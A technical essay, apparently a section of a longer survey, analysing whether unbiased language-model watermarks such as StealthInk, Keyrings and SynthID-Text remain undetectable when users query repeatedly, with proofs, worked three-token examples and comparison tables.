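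Hu and colleagues list the storage as a limitation, since it grows in proportion to the number of responses. The amount is manageable, because at eight bytes per context key, a million 500-token responses a day would add at most 4 gigabytes daily. Coordinating servers that share a history is harder. The same traffic requires nearly 6,000 lookups a second on average, and the sampler cannot choose a token until the lookup finishes. The lookup can start while the model is still computing the next-token distribution, since the context key depends only on earlier tokens. Alternatively, each server could have its own secret key and history, which would remove the need for a shared record but require the detector to test one key per server.

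## Can a watermark that remembers nothing be K-shot stealthy?

A shared history is troublesome to maintain, but no reweighting rule removes the need for one. If the provider uses one secret key and generates each response without regard to earlier ones, a watermark that is 2-shot stealthy leaves no signal to detect.

### Two answers are enough

Let P_W(x|k) be the probability that the service answers a certain prompt with the text x when the secret key is k. A user sends the prompt twice. Given the key, the two answers are independent draws from the same distribution, so both are x with probability P_W(x|k)². The user doesn't know the key, so 2-shot stealthiness concerns the average over keys:

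$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[P_W(x\mid k)^2\big]=P_M(x)^2.$$

A 2-shot stealthy watermark is also 1-shot stealthy, so the average of P_W(x|k) itself is P_M(x). The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}_k\big[P_W(x\mid k)\big]=P_M(x)^2-P_M(x)^2=0.$$

The probability that the service returns x has zero variance across keys, so it equals P_M(x) under every key, except perhaps keys drawn with probability zero. The same holds for every other text. The service's output is therefore independent of the key, and a detector with the right key flags it exactly as often as unmarked text from the same model.

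Wu and colleagues prove this for single-token responses in their paper on key collisions. They use Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a quantity's square is at least the square of its average, with equality only when the quantity is constant. The steps above extend the argument to responses of any length.

x can also stand for a feature of the response, such as opening with a particular word, which is useful because two long essays will almost never match word for word, with or without a watermark. The error always has the same sign because a variance is never negative, so without memory, any given answer or feature turns up twice in a row at least as often as it would from the unmarked model.

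### The size of the effect

The table of six token orders for γ-reweight, with A at 0.5, B at 0.3 and C at 0.2, gives a sense of scale. Depending on the order, A's new probability is 0, 0, 0.6, 1, 0.4 or 1. These average 0.5, as they should, but their squares average 0.42, whereas two independent answers would both be A with probability 0.25. The same calculation for the other tokens and rules, with both answers using one cipher, gives:

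| Outcome of two requests | Unmarked | DiPmark, α = 0.3 | γ-reweight | δ-reweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A both times | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| B both times | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| C both times | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| The two answers agree | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Under δ-reweight the cipher fixes the token, so the answers always agree. Aaronson's rule behaves the same way.

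A user could notice this quite soon. Suppose they ask twenty different questions with these odds, twice each. The unmarked model would give matching answers to an average of 7.6 questions, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, while γ-reweight would give matching answers to an average of 13.6. The difference is clearer in longer runs. Ten A's in a row have a probability of about 1 in 1,000 without a watermark and 1 in 3 with γ-reweight, since two of the six orders make A certain.

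### UWBench's theorem looks at one key at a time

Wu and colleagues prove a related impossibility result in UWBench, their 2025 benchmark. No detectable watermark can preserve the model's distribution when a user repeats a prompt under a fixed key.

The proof begins with the observation that a detectable watermark must change the distribution of responses for at least some keys. If it changed nothing under almost every key, no detector could do better than guess. Take one of the keys that does make a difference, and write P for the model's distribution and Q for the distribution under that key. Wu and colleagues measure their overlap by the Bhattacharyya coefficient,

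$$\mathrm{BC}(P,Q)=\sum_x\sqrt{P(x)\,Q(x)},$$

which is 1 if the distributions are identical and less than 1 otherwise. For m independent responses the coefficient is simply BC(P,Q)^m, which shrinks towards zero. The total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, is at least 1 − BC(P,Q)^m, so it climbs towards 1. With enough responses, the two services become perfectly distinguishable.

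In the three-token example, the order C, A, B turns the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The coefficient is about 0.87, so the distance is at least about 0.75 after 10 answers and at least 0.99 after 34.

The theorem compares the model with the service under one particular key, whereas K-shot stealthiness averages over keys before comparing. Under a fixed key, a detectable watermark fails the comparison with a single response, as the first step of the proof shows, and repeated queries only make the difference easier to see. Large deviations under individual keys can cancel in the average, and for one response they do. The coin service is as far from fair as a coin can be under either key, yet its first answer is a fair bit when averaged over the keys. So the divergence under each key does not by itself rule out K-shot stealthiness.

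The variance argument closes this gap because it works with the average from the start. With two or more responses, the deviations cannot cancel, because squaring gives more weight to the keys that make an answer more likely than to those that make it less likely. Wu and colleagues describe their result as a limit under infinitely many queries, but a service without memory already loses the exact guarantee at the second query.

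*Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between the two standards for its own scheme. Its proof shows equality after averaging over the key, and the paper acknowledges that any fixed key deliberately favours certain content. In its experiments with a fixed key, the diversity of outputs for the same prompt was still within 1.3% of that of unmarked outputs. A theoretically unavoidable deviation may therefore be small, though the proof does not guarantee this.

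### Why ciphers recur

Sending the same prompt twice is the easiest way to make a service reuse a cipher, but any reuse does harm. Wu and colleagues call reuse a key collision and argue that collisions are inevitable because the number of ciphers is finite. If the cipher depends on a context key made of recent tokens, the limit is the number of possible keys. If it depends on the token's position, the limit is the maximum response length, which they put at 10,000 to a million tokens. If the scheme reads its ciphers from a fixed list, the limit is the length of the list.

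A provider could use a new secret key for each response, but the detector would then have to try them all. If one key has a false positive rate of p₀, then M keys tested at the same threshold have a rate of

$$1-(1-p_0)^M.$$

At p₀ = 1%, checking against a hundred keys would flag 63% of unwatermarked texts, and checking against a thousand would flag practically all of them. Wu and colleagues conclude that the number of secret keys must be finite, so collisions must eventually occur.

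The conclusion is correct, but it doesn't show how soon this happens. The formula assumes a fixed threshold, and a provider who raises it can test many keys with only modestly longer text. The supply of five-token context keys would also outlast any real service. In practice, repetition in language causes collisions long before the supply runs out. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025) calls them "an intrinsic feature of language" for this reason.

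Templates are especially reliable at producing repeated context keys. Guo and colleagues consider responses that all contain the same run of words just before the answer, such as "The answer is". If the run is at least as long as the context key, every response has the same context key at the start of the answer, however different the reasoning before it. Adding a random string to the prompt does not help, because the string falls outside the context key.

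The two responses may by then have different next-token distributions, since the model has read different reasoning. Under Aaronson's rule they still tend to agree. Guo and colleagues prove that the two tokens coincide with probability at least

$$\frac{1-\mathrm{TV}}{1+\mathrm{TV}},$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. Even at a distance of 0.2, the tokens match at least two thirds of the time.

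They also work out what partial collisions do. Let ρ be the probability that two responses reach the answer with the same context key, for the first time in each. If the answer is a single token with distribution π, a fixed key and Aaronson's rule raise the probability of agreement to

$$\sum_a\pi_a^2+\rho\Big(1-\sum_a\pi_a^2\Big).$$

For A, B and C, this is 0.69 if the responses collide half the time and 1 if they always do. The result assumes the answers are otherwise independent. Any ρ above zero breaks 2-shot stealthiness unless the answer is certain.

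### The price of a signal

Wu and colleagues measure the harm from a collision by the expected total variation between the model's distribution P and the distribution under a cipher:

$$\mathbb{D}=1-\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_t\min\{P(t),P_W(t\mid\theta)\}\Big].$$

They prove that a watermark with collisions preserves the joint distribution of several responses only if this distance is zero for every P. A rule with zero distance never changes the probabilities, so it adds no watermark.

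For δ-reweight and Aaronson's rule, the distance is 1 − ΣP(t)². For γ-reweight it is never larger than that, and lies between

$$\tfrac12\big(1-\max_t P(t)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12-\max\big\{\max_t P(t)-\tfrac12,\,0\big\}.$$

In the three-token example, the distance is 0.62 for the first two rules and 0.43 for γ-reweight. When two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the distances fall to about 0.02 and 0.01 respectively, so near-certain tokens do little to reduce stealthiness.

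They also carry little signal, for the same reason. A detector that knows the cipher and the model's probabilities and examines a single token can flag marked tokens more often than unmarked ones by at most 𝔻, because total variation is by definition the largest such gap. 𝔻 therefore measures both the evidence available to the key holder and the distortion under a reused cipher.

### The beta-watermark

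Since the two can't be separated, Wu and colleagues let the provider choose the balance between them. Like γ-reweight, their beta-watermark shuffles the vocabulary and divides the line of probabilities at its midpoint. γ-reweight then discards the left half, while the beta-watermark shrinks it to a total probability of β and stretches the right half to 1 − β. At β = 0 the beta-watermark is the same as γ-reweight, and at β = 0.5 it leaves the distribution unchanged.

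In the order C, A, B with β = 0.1, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.42, 0.54 and 0.04, where γ-reweight gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The new distribution is a mixture,

$$P_\beta=(1-2\beta)\,P_\gamma+2\beta\,P_M,$$

where P_γ is the distribution under γ-reweight. This explains why the rule stays unbiased, and it is the same dilution that Chen and colleagues later used to weaken the layers of an ensemble.

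The mixture shrinks every deviation from the model's distribution by a factor of 1 − 2β. The excess probability that two answers agree is a variance, so it shrinks by the square of that factor. The signal in each token also shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2β, and the number of tokens needed for detection grows with the inverse square of the signal. To a good approximation, halving the excess agreement therefore doubles the length of text that the detector needs.

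Wu and colleagues tested the bias on 1,000 prompts with 100 responses each. For each prompt, they took the absolute difference between the average scores of the watermarked and unwatermarked responses, then averaged these differences over the prompts. The baseline is the difference between two unmarked runs, which comes from sampling noise alone. They measured detection separately, on about 2,000 watermarked texts. The second column of the table is a calculation for the three-token example, and the other columns show their results.

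| β | Two answers agree (example) | Shift in perplexity, summaries | Shift in BLEU, translations | Detected at a 1% false positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (γ-reweight) | 0.68 | 0.375 | 1.24 | 94.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.355 | 1.18 | 92.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.345 | 1.03 | 89.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.337 | 0.95 | 71.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.314 | 0.86 | 40.7 |
| Two unmarked runs | 0.38 | 0.303 | 0.77 | – |

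Raising β to 0.1 removed 44% of the BLEU shift above the baseline and lowered the detection rate by less than six percentage points. Raising it to 0.3 removed 80% of the shift but lost more than half of the detections. A β of 0.1 looks like the better trade-off partly because the texts were long enough for many to be detected even with a weaker signal. On short texts, where γ-reweight itself only just succeeds, the same β would reduce detection more.

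The rules that let the cipher determine the token did far worse in this test. Inverse transform sampling, which is δ-reweight, shifted BLEU by 5.54, and Aaronson's rule shifted it by 5.64. Both are unbiased, but on repeated prompts they moved translation scores further from the model's than the biased red-green list with δ = 2, which shifted BLEU by 3.78. The shifts are upward for some prompts and downward for others, so they cancel out in an average over many prompts with one response each.

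With β = 0.1, the beta-watermark also had a smaller BLEU shift than a weaker red-green list with δ = 1 (1.03 against 1.47) and a higher detection rate (89.1% against 76.8%). But it is not 2-shot stealthy for any β below 0.5.

### Why ZMH's guarantee survives

Hu and colleagues prove that ZMH is n-shot-undetectable for every n, while Wu and colleagues list it among the schemes that fail with several responses. These results are compatible because they assume different histories. Hu and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the provider never clears the history. Wu and colleagues describe a history that lasts for a single response, and for that case both papers find only a 1-shot guarantee.

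With a permanent history, the variance argument fails at its first step, because the second answer no longer has the same distribution as the first. Suppose that both answers are the text x. Every context key in the second answer has already occurred in the first, so the sampler draws all of its tokens from the unmarked model. The probability of the pair is

$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[P_W(x\mid k)\,P_M(x)\big]=P_M(x)^2,$$

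with no square of P_W to average. In the three-token example, A comes up twice with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, as it should. UWBench's theorem doesn't apply either, since it assumes that the responses are independent draws from one distribution. Under a fixed key the first response still deviates from the model, but repeating the prompt no longer magnifies the deviation.

Hu and colleagues' formula has no term for the context history, so no detectable watermark, including ZMH, can satisfy it as written for two or more responses. Jiang and colleagues' definition does not have this problem.

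Wu and colleagues note that a method with an unlimited supply of keys might get around their theorem by avoiding collisions, and so preserve the joint distribution. A shared history avoids collisions with a limited supply of keys, but leaves repeated contexts unmarked.

### Three ways out

A provider who wants both a detectable mark and answers that look independent has to give up one of the assumptions in the proof.

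One option is to keep a record of past use. ZMH keeps a context history, but the record can be much smaller. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, take their ciphers from a long secret list of random numbers. If the provider remembers where in the list the last response stopped, the next one can start from there. A list of n numbers then serves n/m responses of m tokens each without collisions before it runs out.

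Another option is to use fresh randomness. Kuditipudi and colleagues prefer to start each response at a random place in the list, so that the provider has nothing to remember. Collisions are then unlikely but still possible. The variance argument still applies, with the whole list as the key and P_W(x|k) as the average over starting points, so exact 2-shot stealthiness is still impossible. But the total difference from independent answers is at most the probability that some part of the list is used twice. A longer list makes that probability as small as the provider likes, though it also slows detection.

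The provider can also accept a small difference, as with the beta-watermark, or one that nobody can detect in practice. Christ and colleagues take the second approach with their undetectable scheme, which relies on one-way functions, functions that are easy to compute and infeasible to invert. Hu and colleagues describe the choice between this approach and their own as one between relying on an attacker's limited computing power and using storage. But their own guarantee also relies on limited computing power when the ciphers come from SHA-256.

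## Can fresh randomness replace the shared record?

A provider that keeps no record can still avoid reusing ciphers if each response uses fresh randomness that the detector can recover later. Four designs get this randomness from different sources. Christ and colleagues use the opening words of the response, while Kuditipudi and colleagues use a random starting point in a long secret list. StealthInk, by Jiang and colleagues, uses a hidden message that changes with the time. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (December 2026) describes a scheme that picks one of several sets of secret keys for each request.

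| Scheme | New randomness | How the detector recovers it | Guarantee over several responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and colleagues | Opening words of the response | Reads them in the text | No efficient test finds a difference |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Starting point in a secret list | Searches the list for the best match | Holds until two responses use the same part of the list |
| StealthInk | Message that includes the time | Counts red tokens for each possible message bit | Fails when several context keys recur |
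| Keyrings | Choice of key set | Tests every set | Answers are slightly too similar |

### A seed from the response itself

Christ and colleagues' sampler draws the first tokens of a response with ordinary random numbers and adds up −log₂ p, where p is the model's probability for each token drawn. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) calls this sum the empirical entropy and describes it as roughly the number of random bits needed to draw the text. When the sum reaches the security parameter λ, the tokens drawn so far become a seed. The cipher for each later token depends on the secret key, the seed and the token's distance from the seed. The text doesn't show where the seed ends, so the detector tries every possible seed length.

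Two responses share ciphers only if they have the same opening. By construction, the model had at most a 2^(−λ) chance of writing that opening, so any given pair collides with at most that probability. A service that writes a million responses a day for a century produces about 7 × 10²⁰ pairs. With λ = 128, the chance of any collision among them is about 2 in 10¹⁸. Stock phrases don't raise this risk, because they barely lower the opening's probability and the sampler therefore generates more text before it starts marking.

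If every token were a choice between A, B and C with the earlier probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the opening would last about 86 tokens. With odds of 99 to 1 at each step, it would last nearly 1,600 tokens, so short answers and most code would carry no watermark.

The scheme is also vulnerable to edits. It generates text in blocks, each seeding the next, so that a detector can work on part of a response. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that replacing any token in a block breaks the mark in the next block, and that blocks must be long to prevent collisions. Guo and colleagues tried a related scheme that combines the context key with a value computed from the start of the response. Inserting or deleting one token spoiled 76 positions on average, compared with 4.4 for plain four-token keys. After insertions and deletions amounting to 10% of the tokens, the test detected 2.6% of marked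 responses at a 1% false positive rate.

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* describes a watermark in which the provider draws a new codeword for each response instead of taking seeds from the text. The codeword is a string of bits that looks random to anyone without the key, and the sampler uses it in place of random numbers. The text then resembles a noisy copy of the codeword, which the key holder can recognise despite some errors. The watermark is undetectable in Christ and colleagues' sense and tolerates scattered substitutions, but the secret key must be as long as the longest response.

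### A random place in a long list

Kuditipudi and colleagues take their ciphers from a list rather than from the text, so repeating a phrase does not cause a cipher to be reused. Each response starts at a random place in the list, because if every response started at the top, the same prompt would always produce the same text.

To find that place, the detector compares every run of k tokens in the text with every run of k numbers in the list and keeps the best match. It then repeats the search with T freshly drawn lists to see how good a match arises by chance. If c of those lists match at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(T + 1). Reaching a p-value of 0.001 therefore takes at least 1,000 searches. For a text of m tokens and a list of n numbers, each search takes time proportional to mnk², because the comparison also allows for inserted and deleted tokens.

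That allowance makes the scheme unusually resistant to editing. With OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, 35 tokens were enough to detect the watermark at a p-value of 0.01, even after random edits to 40–50% of the text. The instruction-following model Alpaca-7B was harder to mark because its answers have less entropy. Only about a quarter of its responses, with a median length of about 100 tokens, reached the same p-value.

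If each response starts at a random position in a list of n numbers that wraps around, two responses of m tokens overlap with probability (2m − 1)/n. Ten responses of 500 tokens form 45 pairs, so keeping the chance of any overlap below 1% requires a list of about 4.5 million numbers. For 1,000 responses, it requires about 50 billion. A provider that remembered where the last response stopped would need only 500,000 numbers to generate the same 1,000 responses with no overlap.

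A longer list hardly weakens the evidence. Kuditipudi and colleagues find that p-values shrink exponentially with the length of the text and grow only in proportion to the length of the list. But the search time also grows in proportion to the length of the list, which must grow with roughly the square of the number of responses. The method therefore suits a provider protecting a few thousand responses better than one serving the public.

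### StealthInk's zeros and doubles

StealthInk's sampler divides the hidden message into chunks, usually of one bit each. At each token, the secret key and a three-token context key determine an ordering of the vocabulary and which chunk the token carries.

The first half of the ordered vocabulary is red if the bit is 0, and the second half is red if it is 1. The sampler lays the tokens along the line from 0 to 1 in that order. It then sets the probability to zero in the interval the red tokens cover and doubles it in that interval's mirror image, but leaves it unchanged where the two intervals overlap.

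For example, if four tokens are ordered C, A, B, D, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the first half, C and A, occupies the interval from 0 to 0.6. For a bit of 0, the mirror image of that interval runs from 0.4 to 1, so the sampler removes the probability below 0.4, leaves it unchanged from 0.4 to 0.6, and doubles it from 0.6 to 1.

| Message bit | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
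| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

For a message bit of 0, this is DiPmark's rule with a cut point α that varies from token to token. α is the smaller of the total probabilities of the two halves of the vocabulary. A bit of 1 has the same effect as reversing the vocabulary order. DiPmark's proof pairs each order with its reverse. The two message bits form the same pair here, so averaging over the bit restores the model's distribution even when the order is fixed.

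For the same reason, one-bit chunks are exactly unbiased for any given message when averaged over orders. Jiang and colleagues claim this for longer chunks too, but their proof wrongly treats a token's place on the line as independent of where the red interval falls. For example, suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and a two-bit chunk makes the first token in the order red. The likely token then has an average probability of 0.65 over all orders. The average is 0.7 only when it is also taken over all four possible chunks.

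For each chunk of the message, the detector counts the tokens that would be red under each possible value and picks the value with the fewest. With 24 bits in 300 tokens, Jiang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.98 and a bit accuracy of 0.92, where guessing would give 0.5. If errors were independent, a message would have about two wrong bits on average, and only 13% of messages would be recovered without error. Tracing a text to one user would therefore require longer texts or an error-correcting code.

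At 200 tokens and a 1% false positive rate, the test detected 85% of marked texts, compared with 98.5% for MPAC, the biased multi-bit scheme. Bit accuracy was 0.87, compared with 0.94 for MPAC. Light paraphrasing of 300-token texts reduced the accuracy of both schemes to about 0.61.

### Does the message make repeated answers independent?

StealthInk clears its context history after each response, so if a context key recurs in the next response, the order is the same and only the message can differ. Random messages are private random numbers, so the proof about services without memory still rules out exact 2-shot stealthiness.

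The failure does not appear with a single recurring token. Suppose two responses share one context key and use independent, uniform bits at that key. For any order, averaging over each bit gives the model's distribution, so the two tokens are as independent as they would be without a watermark.

Two tokens in a response can be correlated when they carry the same bit. Suppose a model fills in a form with two labelled coin tosses, and for simplicity the vocabulary at those positions is just heads and tails. The labels before the tosses are always the same, so both context keys recur in every response. At each position, the order and the bit together determine the outcome, and changing the bit reverses it. If both tosses carry the same bit, changing that bit reverses both outcomes. The tosses therefore either match in every response or differ in every response, depending on the secret key.

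In general, let D₁(x) be the amount by which a bit of 0 raises the probability of token x at one position, and D₂(y) the same for token y at the other. A bit of 1 has the opposite effects. Averaged over orders and independent messages, the probability that both responses contain x and y at these positions is

$$P_M(x)^2P_M(y)^2+\mathbb{E}\big[D_1(x)^2\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_2(y)^2\big].$$

In the coin example, both responses show two heads with probability 1/8, compared with 1/16 for independent tosses. Tokens often share a bit, because spreading 24 bits over 300 tokens gives each bit about 12 tokens. Even among eight recurring context keys, an average of more than one pair shares a bit.

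Much of the message also stays the same between requests. A user's ID does not change, so whenever a recurring context key selects one of its bits, that user gets the same order and the same bit. The timestamp digits in the first few tokens vary the openings, and responses usually diverge from there, but templates can make the same context keys recur later.

Jiang and colleagues consider a prompt that forces a fixed opening such as "ANSWER:". They conclude that the watermark remains stealthy because marking effectively begins after the fixed words. But the first free token has the same context key in every response, and a long enough opening uses up the timestamp digits on words that cannot vary.

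They also accept that simultaneous requests from one user would reveal the mark, since the same tokens would be missing from all the answers, but they consider it practically impossible to make enough of them. However, an application may ask for ten answers in a single request, and all ten will carry the same message unless the provider gives each its own timestamp. An attacker who knows when each answer was written could also group the answers by one digit of the time. With one-bit chunks, half of all answers share any given bit, so the attacker doesn't need simultaneous requests.

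An experiment on forgery gives some evidence of leakage. The attacker sent 30,000 prompts to the marked model, estimated its rule, and used another model to write texts meant to pass as marked. With a one-bit message and one set of prompts, the detector flagged 29% of the StealthInk forgeries at a 10% false positive rate, compared with 60% for MPAC. StealthInk was much harder to forge, but an attacker who had learned nothing would succeed only about 10% of the time. Across the StealthInk tests, the AUC for forgeries against genuine unmarked text ranged from 0.73 to 0.89. It should have been near 0.5 if the attacker had learned nothing, though other differences between the two sets of texts may account for part of the gap.

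### Why was the marked text less surprising?

In the 200-token test with 24-bit messages, StealthInk's text had a median perplexity of 7.14, compared with 8.02 for unmarked text. Jiang and colleagues explain that the red list removes improbable tokens, including weak choices, and that the difference would disappear in a larger sample.

These two explanations conflict. If the rule filtered out improbable tokens, the difference would remain no matter how large the sample of texts. The rule instead chooses the red half at random, so likely tokens lose probability as often as unlikely ones, and the average effect is zero. Perplexity is computed from a single response, so an unbiased watermark must leave the whole distribution of perplexity unchanged, including the median.

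Chance could explain the difference, but the follow-up measurements only partly support this. With 200-token responses, the difference in mean perplexity was 0.62 for 100 prompts and 0.79 for 200. It fell to 0.25 when the 200 responses were 1,000 tokens long. StealthInk's perplexity was lower in all 24 comparisons of means and medians, but these are not independent because several use the same unmarked texts. In summarization, the difference went in both directions. Either the samples were unlucky or the software departed slightly from the published rule. A test with standard errors and several secret keys could distinguish between the two.

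### Keyrings and Gumbel-max sampling

Mistral's scheme uses Gumbel-max sampling, which is Aaronson's rule in another form. For each token, the sampler computes a number u between 0 and 1 and converts it into Gumbel noise,

$$g=-\ln(-\ln u).$$

It then picks the token with the largest ln p + g. This is also the token with the smallest −ln u / p, the waiting time in Aaronson's rule, so it picks each token with probability exactly p.

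*Watermarking in vLLM* (Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz, 2026), an article about open-source software for running language models, gives an example with three words: "table" at 18%, "mat" at 57% and "chair" at 25%. If the values of u are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, the totals are 0.54, −0.75 and −0.71, so "table" is chosen even though it is the least likely word. Over 20,000 draws, the words appeared at close to their original rates.

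With a fixed key and context, the winning token is always the same. *TextSeal2* (2026) describes an earlier remedy, TextSeal, which chooses randomly between two keys for each token. Guo and colleagues prove that this removes at most half of the excess agreement between answers, and only 18% if the sampler uses the second key a tenth of the time.

Keyrings instead holds L sets of m keys and secretly chooses one set for each request. Two requests get the same set with probability 1/L, and otherwise their ciphers are independent. Guo and colleagues' theorem for randomly chosen keys implies that the excess agreement falls by a factor of L. The following table applies this result to the choice between A, B and C, treating each set as a single key. The last two columns show how much harder detection becomes when the detector tests L keys at an overall false positive rate of 0.1%, using a normal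 approximation.

| Sets, L | Two answers agree | z-score required | Text required, relative to one set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.09 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 3.48 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 0.42 | 3.84 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 0.39 | 4.16 | 1.8 |
| Unmarked | 0.38 | – | – |

With 64 sets, the provider removes 98% of the excess, but the detector needs about 80% more text and has 64 times as much to check. In Guo and colleagues' measurements on trivia questions, a single key raised agreement by 85.4% and a random choice among 16 keys raised it by 4.8%, close to the 5.3% that the formula predicts. Detection fell sharply on text with little entropy, from 51.6% with one key to 29.1% with 16 in their test with mathematics problems in a fixed data format.

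Some excess repetition always remains because answers can share a set. If a user collects ten answers from a service with 64 sets, the chance that at least two share one is about 52%. Keyrings can optionally mix private random noise into the keyed noise, so that even two answers from the same set may differ. The combined noise has the same distribution as before, so each token stays unbiased, but the detector can reproduce only the keyed part.

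Testing many keys requires very small p-values, where a normal approximation becomes unreliable. Gumbel-max sampling has an advantage here. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) gives the usual statistic for a text of n tokens,

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\ln(1-u_i),$$

where uᵢ is the recomputed number for the token that appears. In unmarked text, each term follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the distribution of the sum is known exactly. In marked text, the mean is 1.5 for a token that had a probability of one half, 2.9 for one that had a probability of 0.1, and barely above 1 for a near-certain one.

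Near-certain tokens add noise and almost no signal. Mistral's detector, TextOrca, weights each token according to its probability. A weighted sum of exponential variables still has an exact formula for its tail, so the detector can compute p-values without calibrating on unmarked text. The method also detected more of TextSeal's marked responses than TextSeal's own detector did.

Mistral detected 91–95% of marked 256-token responses from its model ML4 at a target false positive rate of 0.1%. It compared schemes at the same loss of diversity, measured by Self-BLEU, which tracks how much a model's responses resemble one another. The limit was an increase of 3.3 points over unmarked text. Under this limit, Keyrings detected more marked texts than SynthID-Text and TextSeal2, and it also did so on two Qwen models. The increase in Self-BLEU is a direct sign that the responses were not K-shot stealthy.

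Mistral advertises two guarantees for the method and has checked them with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The first is that every token follows the model's distribution exactly. The second is that TextOrca's p-values are conservative, meaning they do not overstate the evidence. Neither guarantee implies that responses are independent of each other, and no proof could establish that when the number of key sets is limited.

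### Users who choose each prompt after reading the last answer

Undetectability already covers users who adapt their prompts, because the test in Christ and colleagues' definition can also use adaptive prompts. Detection needs a separate guarantee that someone who refines a text over many exchanges and publishes pieces of several answers cannot escape the detector by choosing prompts cleverly. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024) found in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* that earlier definitions covered only one text from one prompt.

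Cohen and colleagues prove that Christ and colleagues' scheme is robust to adaptive prompts. Whatever prompts the user chooses, text that contains a sufficiently unpredictable block of the model's output word for word remains detectable, except with negligible probability. An earlier version of Cohen and colleagues' paper claimed that, for certain schemes, robustness to adaptive prompts follows from ordinary robustness, but they withdrew that claim as incorrect. They only conjecture that the stronger guarantee holds for two code-based schemes, including the one in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*.

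Their main construction uses an undetectable scheme to identify users. The provider creates two secret keys for each bit position in the user IDs, one for 0 and one for 1, and marks a user's text with the keys that match their ID. For 180 million users, an ID takes 28 bits, so the detector needs 56 keys instead of one for every user. Unlike StealthInk's message, the ID can stay the same in every response without revealing anything, because the underlying scheme draws its randomness from the text.

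Identifying a user takes far more text than detecting the watermark. For L bits and security parameter λ, the proof requires a number of unpredictable blocks proportional to Lλ. With 28 bits and λ = 128, that product is about 3,600, so a single answer would be much too short unless the constant is tiny. If up to c users combine their outputs, the provider can still identify at least one of them without accusing an innocent user, but the required number of blocks grows slightly faster than c².

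## What do watermarks in commercial use promise about repeated queries?

Google has marked Gemini's text with SynthID-Text since 2024, and Anthropic adopted a version of the same method for its Claude models in 2026. Google published its algorithm with a precise guarantee, which covers one response at a time. Anthropic has published neither its settings nor a guarantee.

### A knockout tournament among tokens

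SynthID-Text computes its cipher from the secret key and the last four tokens. The cipher consists of m scoring functions, g₁ to g_m, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a pseudorandom score of 0 or 1. Dathathri and colleagues generally use m = 30 in their experiments. The sampler then chooses the next token by a tournament:

1. It draws 2^m candidates from the model's distribution with ordinary random numbers. The same token can appear many times.
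2. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher g₁ score wins, and a coin toss settles ties.
3. It pairs the winners at random and compares them by g₂, then continues in the same way up to g_m.
4. It outputs the one token that is left.

Three rounds need 8 candidates, but 30 rounds would need more than a billion for every token. A program can get the same result by applying each round directly to the probabilities. If r is the total probability of the tokens that score 0, one round multiplies a token's probability by 1 + r if it scores 1 and by r if it scores 0. STA-1 uses the same two multipliers for its green and red tokens, so SynthID-Text is in effect a stack of STA-1 layers.

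The detector recomputes the scores from the text and the key, without the model, and averages them over all T tokens and all m rounds:

$$\text{Score}(x)=\frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}g_\ell(x_t).$$

In unmarked text, the average is about 0.5. If the model always chose between A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the g₁ scores of marked text would average 0.655. Later rounds contribute less because each round uses up some of the entropy. Dathathri and colleagues therefore also propose a weighted average and a score that they train on marked and unmarked examples.

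### Why each match has two competitors

The tournament is unbiased when each match has two competitors. Before the scores are known, both tokens are equally likely to score higher, and a coin toss settles ties, so each wins half the time. The winner is therefore a random pick between two draws from the model's distribution, and it follows that distribution too. The same argument applies to every later round, whose entrants are independent draws from the distribution that the previous round produced.

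With three competitors the argument fails, because copies of a token share a score. Suppose the sampler draws A, A and B. A random pick would choose A 2/3 of the time. But A has the higher score only 1/4 of the time, and so does B. In the remaining half of cases the scores are equal, and A wins 2/3 of those. Overall, A wins 7/12 of the time, which is less than 2/3 because its second copy helps only when the scores are equal.

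The following table gives A's probability after one round for all eight combinations of scores, which are equally likely.

| Scores of A, B, C | Two competitors | Three competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.6 | 0.62 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.65 | 0.695 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.35 | 0.245 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
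| Average | 0.5 | 0.485 |

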